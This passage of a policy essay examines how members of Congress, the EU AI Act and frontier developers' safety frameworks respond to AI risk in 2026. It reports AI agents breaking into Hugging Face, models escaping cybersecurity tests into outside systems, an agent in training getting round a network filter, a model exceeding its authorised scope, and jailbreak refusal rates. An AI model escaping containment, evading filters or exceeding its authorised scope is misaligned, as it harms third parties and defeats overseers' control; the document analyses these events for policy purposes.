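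Foster, a physicist, has said that he became much more worried about AI over five years because evolution has produced many deceptive strategies in living things, and he sees an analogy with AI. Mitt Romney, one of the two Republicans behind the early bill on extreme risks, retired from the Senate in January 2025, so the Senate lost a concerned member without anyone changing their mind.

Legislators' scores can change easily, as one reporter's database shows. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, published before the September alarm, sorted 256 members into critical, positive and mixed. The reporter emailed every member to check their category, and worried Democratic press officers began to call. She ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in the critical category. One of those she moved was Dave Min of California, who had said at the April roundtable, "I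 fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." His reply to her email praised AI's "tremendous innovation" and also mentioned safety. Min may not have changed his mind between the two statements, and a tracker based on only one of them would have misclassified him.

The 151 silent members create a similar problem. One who first spoke about catastrophic risk in September appears to have changed her mind, even if she had held the same view for years. And if members keep the same grade because of an old statement, the count can't fall when they quietly lose interest.

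Replacement is probably not the main reason the real counts differ, since a typical election replaces well under a quarter of the House, and only about a third of senators face election at a time. How much of the remaining difference comes from persuasion is unknown. Finding out would be fairly cheap, because the January analysis cost only about $300 to run. Someone could apply Amram's grades to statements that members still in office made before January. Dartmouth's *New Tool Tracks What Members of Congress Say and Do* describes a dashboard that catalogues the public statements of all 535 members every day, which would be a more consistent source than two separate web searches.

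### Why members spoke up in September

There is no usable count, but many members clearly said things in September 2026 that they had not said before. New evidence alone does not explain the timing well. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. Seven weeks later, in the week of Coxon's announcement, Hawley told OpenAI that his subcommittee was investigating the breach, and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company about it. Congress's usual August recess explains some of the delay. The breach may still have mattered a great deal, because a warning about uncontrollable AI is easier to believe when hundreds of AI agents have just broken into a company.

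Coxon himself fits the timing better. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser, told the Wall Street Journal that most politicians were hearing from a researcher for the first time. That can't be true of the Senate, because Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, had organised three AI briefings for all senators and nine closed forums in the previous Congress, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. But a senator can attend a briefing without feeling any need to act, and Coxon's story was much easier to repeat. He had given up his shares, and people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed with him.

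The sacrifice is a fair reason to update, but his colleagues' agreement adds less than it seems to. They worked at the same company and had presumably seen much of the same evidence, so a legislator who treats them as independent witnesses is counting that evidence more than once.

Some members were probably following others' lead. A Republican who might have kept quiet about human extinction could see that Luna had already called for a special session, and a cautious Democrat could see dozens of colleagues speaking out. This would help explain why so many proposals appeared within a day or two. But the timing would be similar if members were all reacting to the same news, and nobody appears to have separated the two explanations.

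Voters' concern explains the timing less well. When Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the early Senate bill, it cited polling in which 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilisation. That was before 2025, so the public was worried long before most of Congress reacted. Public opinion may still have made it safe for members to speak out eight weeks before an election. Butler and Nickerson's experiment showed that legislators respond when they learn what their constituents think. Chellie Pingree, a Democrat from Maine, told NOTUS that it would be hard to defend a pro-business position to constituents who were losing their jobs to AI. However, a member who is responding to pressure about jobs may have no view on catastrophe.

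Coxon's resignation most likely determined when members spoke, while the breach and the public mood made them more willing to. If so, some of these positions may not last, because attention to the resignation will fade. Amram is more hopeful, and thinks getting Congress to act in 2027 is feasible. He thinks further warning shots or another media event as big as Coxon's would improve the chances by generating popular support.

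### Those who did not move

President Trump had said earlier that he favoured kill switches and other steps to keep AI safe, but he warned that burdensome regulation could hurt the United States in the technology race. House Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres and gave no sign of wanting to do more. Solender quotes no explanation from Johnson, but he quotes Greg Landsman, a Democrat, who summed up the Speaker's attitude as "don't care". Landsman is a political opponent of Johnson and was speaking two months before an election.

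Other Republicans had explained their positions to NOTUS before the alarm. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI "a China issue" as well as an economic and security one. Vince Fong of California thought more regulation now would stifle innovation, and Tom McClintock, also of California, wanted as little government involvement as possible.

The argument about competing with China doesn't depend on AI being safe. More evidence of danger may not weaken it and can even strengthen it, as Dusty Johnson's questions at the 2025 hearing showed. Barr would be more likely to change his mind if he saw evidence about China, such as whether its government would keep an agreement, or evidence that safety rules would slow AI development only a little. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat whom Amram grades A, agrees that China matters but draws the opposite conclusion. In September he called for urgent talks with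 China on safety guardrails and testing.

Some Democrats were unmoved too. The senior Democrat on one House committee, who spoke to Solender anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Distrusting predictions of doom is sensible in most cases, since nearly all of them have been false. But applied strictly, that rule would discount every warning of extinction, including a correct one, so it needs an exception for warnings backed by good evidence. The same lawmaker supported a select committee on AI because it would save their own staff from having to learn about the subject.

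A third group doubted Coxon himself. Cruz and David Sacks shared posts about whether he had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz can distrust Coxon and still think, without contradiction, that AI might help somebody build a biological weapon.

Members such as Nathaniel Moran fell between those who were alarmed and those who were unmoved. He had backed the kill-switch bill, but in September he wrote that "we need AI to flourish" and asked for deliberate, prudent policymaking.

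### Whether party now fixes positions

Nearly 70% of the Republicans in NOTUS's database were generally positive about AI, while nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Fewer than 15% of each party held the opposite view. In 2024, by contrast, all 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats on a House task force supported the same 85 recommendations. Seth Magaziner, a Democrat from Rhode Island, blames Trump's hands-off approach for ending much of that cooperation.

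But these categories cover attitudes to AI in general, including data centres, privacy and jobs, so they are weak evidence of members' views on catastrophic risk. A member can be enthusiastic about AI in medicine and still fear that it will help someone make a pathogen. The January count showed no obvious party pattern in who took AGI seriously, although most of the members who worried most about existential risk were Democrats.

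Earlier surveys suggest that party affects what politicans want to do about AI more than how dangerous they think it is. In Hatz and colleagues' survey, local Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, but Democrats were more supportive of almost every policy, from bias audits of hiring software to rules that AI systems must be safe before companies deploy them. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a similar pattern among 129 state legislators surveyed in late 2021 and early 2022. Social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76% of the Democrats and 70% of the Republicans, but 67% of the Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of the Republicans. Only about 2% of the invited legislators took part, and only about 43 of them were Democrats, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

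Jacobson and colleagues also studied how four state AI laws passed, to find out what makes the subject partisan. In 2019 Idaho considered a bill on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. The original version required proof that the software was free of bias, and legislators argued about whether racial bias was a problem. The sponsor dropped that requirement but kept the transparency requirement, and the bill passed unanimously. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, Republicans opposed an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race. In 2021 Colorado regulated insurers' use of AI to prevent discrimination, and the vote split along party lines.

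AI tends to become partisan when a bill connects it to an argument the parties were already having. Jacobson and colleagues looked only at bills that passed, so they may have missed other ways partisanship can block a law. The Idaho vote is also poor evidence of what legislators believed about algorithms, because the bail industry helped write the bill and stood to lose business if judges used the software to release more people.

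If the same pattern holds in Congress, Klobuchar's bill should be easier for Republicans to support than Ro Khanna's proposal for a new federal regulator, because Republicans have long opposed new agencies and have no tradition of tolerating biological weapons. The September reactions fit this prediction so far, but a few days of statements are weak evidence.

Party loyalty was also weaker among Democrats than NOTUS's percentages suggest. Most of the members who asked for a different category were Democrats who did not want to look hostile to AI. Only one Republican office asked for a change, and it wanted its member listed as very positive instead of mixed. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told NOTUS that the AI industry was spending a tremendous amount of money on the election, which gives members of either party a reason to moderate their criticism.

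If legislators' positions were strongly linked to their party, replacing legislators would also matter more. Support for regulation would rise when the party more inclined to regulate AI gained seats, and fall when it lost them, even if nobody had been persuaded.

### Britain

*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on 8 September that bills in both the United States and the United Kingdom sought to prohibit superintelligent AI. The report came out on the day of Coxon's announcement, so the British bill was almost certainly not a response to him. The bill is weak evidence of what members of Parliament other than its sponsors think. British MPs also vote with their parties more reliably than members of Congress do, so a count like Amram's would be less useful for predicting British law, which depends more on whether ministers and party leaders change their positions.

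## Why laws and public institutions change slowly

Suppose the legislator who raised her estimate of the chance of losing control of AI agents from 5% to 24% sits in the US House of Representatives. She now publicly supports a law requiring frontier developers to let outside evaluators test their models. Her bill can still fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's beliefs about AI.

Lawmakers are short of time, and AI competes for their attention with everything else in the news and in their districts. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) quotes a former government researcher who compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs".

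The legislator also needs someone who can write the bill, which has to specify which models it covers, what the evaluators may see and what happens when a model fails. Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. In *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*, Rusbridger draws a comparison with the financial crisis of 2008, when hardly anyone outside the financial firms understood the derivatives that caused it. He also recalls a senator asking Mark Zuckerberg in 2018 how Facebook could stay in business if it was free, though he chose his examples for comedy, and a senator who asks a silly question may have excellent staff. If the legislator has to rely on a frontier developer for expertise, the developer helps write the rules that will govern it.

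The committee system in Congress is another obstacle. AI affects national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, and the committees that share responsibility for it seldom act together, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Some House Democrats want a single committee on AI, which might help. But LaCasse (2026) notes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that they may struggle to win over colleagues whose committees already oversee AI.

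Her bill then has to get through a House committee, win a place on the Speaker's schedule and pass a vote. It has to get through the same three steps in the Senate, where most bills need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. The two chambers must agree on one text, and the president must sign it. Somebody can stop the bill at any of these eight points. If it has an 80% chance of getting past each, and the chances are independent, its chance of becoming law is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. In practice the chances are linked, because a president or party leader who wants a bill can help it past several of these points.

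Companies can lobby at any of them, and not always against regulation. LaCasse reports that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI urged members of Congress to pass mandatory national safety requirements. A company that expects regulation has a good reason to help choose the rules early, so its request doesn't show that OpenAI would accept the legislator's bill. Chinnu Parinandi, a political scientist interviewed in the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), thinks that the small number of large AI companies should in theory make coordination easier. But if they all agree, governments will find it hard to make them do something they don't want to do.

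Legislators may also run out of time. When Congress returned on 14 September 2026, amid alarm over Jacob Coxon's resignation, the House had four legislative days left before members went home to campaign. A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress must be reintroduced in the next one. Economic conditions can also make legislators cautious. Parinandi found that between 2018 and 2022, US states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation or unemployment rose, which he attributes to fear of being blamed for lost jobs.

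### What policymakers say gets in the way

Between late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI and biotechnology about how they saw the obstacles. Each interview lasted 30 to 80 minutes. Some interviewees were civil servants in the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers started with contacts they trusted and found others through them. This gave them access to some very senior people, but the sample was not representative.

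Most interviewees doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a global catastrophe. Nathan and Hyams sorted the obstacles that interviewees named into three levels. The top level was economic and strategic competition between countries. The director of one non-governmental organisation said that regulating in one place might just encourage companies to move elsewhere.

Interviewees described short-term incentives, such as responding to the day's news and competing with other agencies for budgets. Catastrophic risks also tend to slip off the agenda because they rarely look urgent, and existing policies are hard to change once they are under way. Language was another obstacle. A health ministry that asks the treasury to fund "preparedness" has to explain what the word means, though it has no standard definition, and what return the treasury can expect. One interviewee thought that talk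 of global catastrophic risk scared senior leaders and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that in three to five years they could tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". By 2026, retired generals were answering the Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which included questions about human extinction.

The interviewees identified no new individual-level obstacles. Individuals probably do get in the way sometimes, but people may not recognize their own failings. Nathan and Hyams also noticed that interviewees rarely mentioned reforms to government institutions unless asked, and were more hopeful about work outside government.

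One story from the interviews shows that a rule can change without the person who formally makes it changing their beliefs. An interviewee persuaded a senior aide to a member of Congress that some catastrophic risks deserved more attention. Together they changed a small piece of wording in a directive, and significant funding went to ethics research. The interviewee said the member neither cared about the issue nor really understood it.

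Several interviewees expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, one senior expert predicted that the world would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, as the United States had done with terrorism after 11 September 2001. The study is too small to show how common any of these obstacles is, and it predates ChatGPT. But Nathan and Hyams point out that something similar has happened with climate change, where many senior officials have accepted the science for years without acting decisively. If AI follows the same course, getting officials to act may be harder than persuading them that it is dangerous.

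### Long stillness and sudden change

The idea that governments wait for a shock is part of a broader theory. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones described a pattern they called punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. A policy stays almost the same for years or decades and then changes a lot in a short time.

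In their account, legislators cannot follow every subject, so they leave most of them to small groups of officials, committee members and companies. Each group tends to share a view of its subject, much like the frames that Orlikowski and Gash found inside companies. New evidence that conflicts with this view has little effect, because the group does not want to act on it and others who might are not following the subject. When the subject attracts wider attention, outsiders describe it in a new way, and courts, state governments and rival committees start to claim some authority over it. The old policy can then collapse quickly.

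In the 1950s, a small circle of officials and companies promoted civilian nuclear power in the United States as a source of cheap energy. From the late 1960s, critics raised safety concerns in the newspapers, then in the courts and before state regulators. American utilities placed their last reactor orders of the century in 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island. The policy of expanding nuclear power was already failing before the accident, which gets much of the credit for ending it.

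Jones, Baumgartner and others later found the same pattern in government budgets. Most annual changes are tiny, a few are enormous, and moderate changes are rarer than a bell curve would predict. A government that budgets this way departs from Bayes' rule because it responds too little to most evidence and may then respond too much to whatever evidence arrives when people are paying attention.

In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for action within a few days, which looks like the start of such a change. But a burst of attention can fade without producing a law. The theory does not predict when a sudden change will come or which way it will go, and sudden changes are much easier to recognise afterwards. The theory does suggest that people who want a well-designed rule should draft it beforehand, because there may be no time once everybody is interested.

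### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is the best case for studying these delays, because the EU changed the draft after ChatGPT appeared, amended the finished law in 2026 and published its reasons for the amendment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act, with rules for particular uses of AI |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with added rules for general-purpose models |
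| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models begin |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those developers |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

Within about a year of ChatGPT's release, EU negotiators dropped the assumption that they could regulate AI one use at a time. That was quick for a law that 27 countries had to agree on, but making the new approach enforceable took much longer. The Commission could not fine the developer of a general-purpose model until 44 months after ChatGPT appeared.

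The European Commission can now evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, then moved fairly quickly. It sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

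The Act also assumes that the danger begins when a company puts a model on the market, but OpenAI's agents escaped during a test. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about the Act's reach, with some arguing that it covers only models already on the market. But a Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules, which the Commission will not apply during testing, do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts reject the official's reading, legislators will have to revise the Act again to cover similar breaches.

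The Commission also lacked information. On 6 November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the companies had filed incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. She said the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and the Commission sometimes learned of incidents from the press. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. That would be five or six months after the breach, even though the law was already in force.

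### Why Europe delayed its high-risk rules

Under the Act, a "high-risk" system is one whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or rights. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples such as software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams, decides who gets a loan or assists in robotic surgery. Officials had similar uses in mind in 2020, so unexpected changes in the technology don't explain why the rules for them are late.

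The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the dates, officially attributes the delay to late technical standards, which would show companies how to comply, and to delays in setting up the national authorities that would supervise companies. It also states that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs too much. Joerg Heidrich, a lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, thought a delay was inevitable because companies could not realistically have met the August 2026 deadline.

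When the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, Virkkunen insisted that it was not backing down from the rules. TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* notes that large American and European technology companies had reportedly lobbied Brussels to ease them. Both the lobbying and the missing standards favoured delay, so we can't tell from the outcome which mattered more. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the change for a different reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels gave itself more time without fixing this.

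The delay will also have effects after it ends. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system on the market before its deadline comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly. (Separate provisions cover systems for public authorities.) A company that starts selling a recruitment tool to private employers in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting those rules. Under the original date, it would have had to comply from its first sale.

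However, the same regulation shows that the EU can act quickly. It took eight months from proposal to law and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline it postponed. After "nudification" apps spread, it also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or material showing child sexual abuse, with effect from 2 December 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) adds that the regulation gave the AI Office wider powers to investigate and inspect, and left the duties on general-purpose models on schedule. Despite institutional inertia, the EU tightened rules where the harm was obvious and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product.

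### How much AI changes during a delay

One way to put a number on the lag is to ask how much AI's abilities grow while a rule waits. Researchers often measure those abilities by the length of task a model can complete about half the time, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that this length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Several estimates from 2026, including one by Anthropic, put the doubling time at about four months. The growth during a delay is then:

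> growth factor = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amended Act, gives the delay as 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for those in products. If the length of the tasks AI models can manage doubles every four months, it grows 16-fold in 16 months, for example from one hour to 16 hours, or two working days. At the older pace of doubling every seven months, it grows about fivefold. Over the 12-month delay, it grows eightfold at the faster pace and about threefold at the older one.

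How dangerous a model is depends on its task, what it has access to and whether anyone is watching, as well as how long it can work. A model that can work for 16 hours is therefore not 16 times as dangerous as one that can work for one hour. The calculation also assumes that the trend continues. Task length hardly matters for many of the systems that the EU gave more time. Software that unfairly rejects a job applicant, for example, can do so in a second.

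The calculation is more useful as a warning that the rules may be outdated by the time they apply. People are writing standards for high-risk systems with today's products in mind. By December 2027, an employer might give an AI agent the whole job of finding, interviewing and ranking candidates, and a standard written for CV-sorting software may be a poor fit. A longer delay allows more time to finish the standards but also makes them more likely to describe an old product.

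### New York, Washington and London

New York has moved faster than Congress. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the legislature first passed it. Large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. Such a law would probably not have made the Hugging Face breach public much sooner, because most of the delay came before OpenAI noticed the breach.

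Whether an AI safety bill becomes law in California can depend on one person, the governor. In 2024 Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. LaCasse reports that in 2026 Newsom signed two narrower AI safety bills without that requirement. One of them gives the state until January 2029 to set up a register of AI auditors, so even a successful bill can take more than two years to have its full effect.

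Congress has passed many provisions on AI, but few constrain developers. *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, covers 147 provisions that became law between January 2020 and March 2025. It found that most commissioned studies, supported research or brought people together, and that very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Most of the 147 were part of annual defence bills. Because those bills have to pass every year, provisions included in them avoid many of the points at which a separate AI bill could fail.

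LaCasse reports that Senator John Thune was also involved in the September 2026 talks between Klobuchar and Cruz on an AI safety bill. His involvement mattered because he controls the Senate's schedule as majority leader. By mid-September the senators had published no text, and The Straits Times judged that none of the House proposals was close to becoming law before the campaign. In November, Amram was discussing how to get Congress to act in 2027.

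Britain's delay is the hardest to blame on obstacles in the legislature. In July 2024, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models. Its update on AI policy in September 2026 listed no such bill, and a parliamentary committee on human rights called that month for a comprehensive one. A British government with a large majority can get most bills through Parliament, so the delay must come mostly from ministers' priorities, or from worries about investment and relations with Washington. Removing the obstacles in Congress might likewise achieve little if its leaders did not want a law.

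### When delay is prudent

The EU has avoided one mistake by legislating slowly. If it had passed the Commission's 2021 draft within a year, the law would have had no category for ChatGPT, and the EU would have had to start again. Early rules for electricity had problems too. Parinandi describes how elected politicians in American cities in the early 20th century held electricity prices down to please voters, which left the companies unable to pay for improvements. State commissions later took over regulation.

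David Collingridge described the underlying problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can change its course easily, but they do not know enough about its effects to choose well. By the time the effects are clear, people and companies depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Waiting to find out which rule is better is worthwhile only if the rule lasts long enough to make up for the delay. Suppose legislators have two drafts, one that would prevent €100 million of harm a year and one that would prevent €40 million, but they can't yet tell which is which. If they choose now, they will prevent €70 million a year on average. If they wait 16 months to find out, they forgo about €93 million of prevented harm, then prevent an extra €30 million a year. Making up the loss takes about another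 three years, by which time an AI rule may well be out of date.

The example assumes that a bad choice is permanent. If legislators could replace the worse rule with the better one after 16 months, they should act now, because they would learn just as much and prevent some harm in the meantime. Institutional inertia therefore strengthens the argument for delay, because it makes laws harder to correct. The argument weakens if the harm in those 16 months could be catastrophic, since a better law passed afterwards could not make up for mass death.

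Collingridge's dilemma may be worse for AI because officials who wait may not gain the understanding that waiting is supposed to bring. Models are improving so quickly that officials may come to understand last year's models just as companies replace them.

Officials may call for more evidence out of either prudence or inertia. A prudent official should be able to say what evidence is missing, who is collecting it and what decision would follow from each possible result, and will act on the evidence when it arrives rather than find a new reason to wait. Congress's many studies could be a sign of either prudence or inertia. ETO's count does not show whether later laws used the results, but tracing what happened to each study could.

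The European delay seems only partly justified. Companies could not follow standards that did not exist, so moving the date was reasonable. But European standards bodies and national governments had caused the problem by being late, and how much blame they deserve depends on why. If writing standards for AI is unusually hard, the standards bodies may have needed longer. If some governments appointed their authorities on time and others with similar resources did not, the late ones have less of an excuse.

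The EU chose fixed dates that do not depend on whether the standards are ready, which will make its reasons for the delay easier to judge. The delay will look prudent if the standards are finished by December 2027 and the rules begin on time. If the standards are ready and the EU postpones the rules anyway, the standards were probably not the real reason.

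## How AI developers revise their own safety rules

A frontier developer can change its own safety rules without legislative approval, and it usually sees the evidence about the risks before anyone else does. It publishes the most important of these rules in a safety framework, which explains how it will handle catastrophic risks.

A safety framework is mostly a list of if-then rules. The company picks a dangerous ability, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and sets a capability threshold, the level at which the ability requires more protection. It then tests new models against the threshold. If a model reaches it, the company must add certain safeguards before releasing the model, and sometimes before training it further.

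In announcing version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) describes how the first version, from 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 included filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic switched them on for the relevant models in May 2025. The first version left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because Anthropic did not yet know what more capable models would need.

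OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, has High and Critical thresholds. A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a broad goal.

AI developers' safety rules began as voluntary promises, but California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to publish similar documents. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements.

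### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

In its original policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic pledged to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards could not keep up. Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, released in February 2026, and gave three reasons for doing so.

First, Anthropic found the thresholds harder to apply than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and done little about safety. Third, one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone.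 Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It adds a roadmap of nonbinding public goals and a risk report every three to six months.

In the 29 months since the first version, Anthropic had learned that danger is hard to measure and that others would not follow its example. This changed its view of what one company could achieve. None of its reasons for the revision was that AI had turned out to be less dangerous.

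In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any developer's safety commitments worthless. An Anthropic employee who took significant responsibility for the policy change defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed revisions and had included a warning that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was to blame for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

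The critics have the stronger argument, because a company that means "we will pause if our rivals do" can write that. But it would have been less honest for Anthropic to keep the pledge and define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, which outsiders would have found much harder to notice.

A later dispute supports Anthropic's complaint about thresholds. The policy's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI doubling the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed an early warning threshold.

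METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most, but not all, of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused 60% of the extra speed, it multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.5, and if it caused all of it, by 1.9. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration", as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

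### OpenAI's pauses and the release of Astra

OpenAI acted quickly once it discovered the Hugging Face breach. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, on the latest models it planned to release. It delayed its largest planned run until 28 August.

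Meanwhile, OpenAI was testing a new model, Astra. On 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It published this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was OpenAI's first Critical model. In one expert-led test, Astra built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file.

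In the same announcement, OpenAI declared Astra safe enough to release. Its rules allow the launch of a model rated Critical if it has stronger safeguards. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and trained the model to refuse more harmful requests. When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, it refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters may catch some of the attempts it does not refuse.

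OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays" to its research, though it gave no sum. It estimated that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the safeguards can also mistake customers' legitimate work for an attack and stop it.

Outsiders could see when Astra came out and who could use it, but they had to rely on OpenAI's account for most of the rest. For example, OpenAI believes, based on its own testing after the breach, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented it. The new controls on training did not end the problem. The Press Trust of India reported another pause in September, after an agent in training got round a network filter. Later that month, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that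 OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google after July

Anthropic found that its models had got out of cybersecurity tests and into outside organisations' systems. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It later resumed the evaluations. METR, which helped document the Hugging Face breach, is now investigating Anthropic's incidents too, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

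Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied in September that the industry did not need to slow down together. ETV Bharat reported that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. His view would be reasonable if a careless company harmed only itself, but a catastrophe would also harm people outside the company that caused it.

Google's conduct is harder to assess. Its AI division, Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's call to slow down, and at the end of September Google limited initial access to its new model, Gemini 4 Argon. Companies may restrict a launch for safety, but they also do so when they are short of computing power.

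| Change | Evidence the company had | Delay | Cost to the company | Could outsiders verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge | Ambiguous tests, little government action | 29 months after the first policy | Lost trust, but no future pause to honour | The new text, yes |
| OpenAI pauses training | The Hugging Face breach | Days after discovery | Two weeks of some training, more for the largest run | No |
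| OpenAI restricts Astra | Its own tests and expert assessments | One day to warn, 25 more to confirm | Later release, more computing, interrupted customers | The restrictions, but not most of the tests |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests | Not public | A planned launch | Only through press reports |
| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations | Its models' intrusions into outside systems | Not public | Several weeks of testing and some training | Partly, once METR reports |
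| Meta delays Muse | Safety and security concerns | Not public | A later launch | No |
| Google limits access to Argon | Not public | Not public | Fewer early customers | The limits, but not the reason |

### Why a worried company may still not slow down

The employees who signed the July letter wrote that every company is under pressure "not to unilaterally slow", according to the text in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

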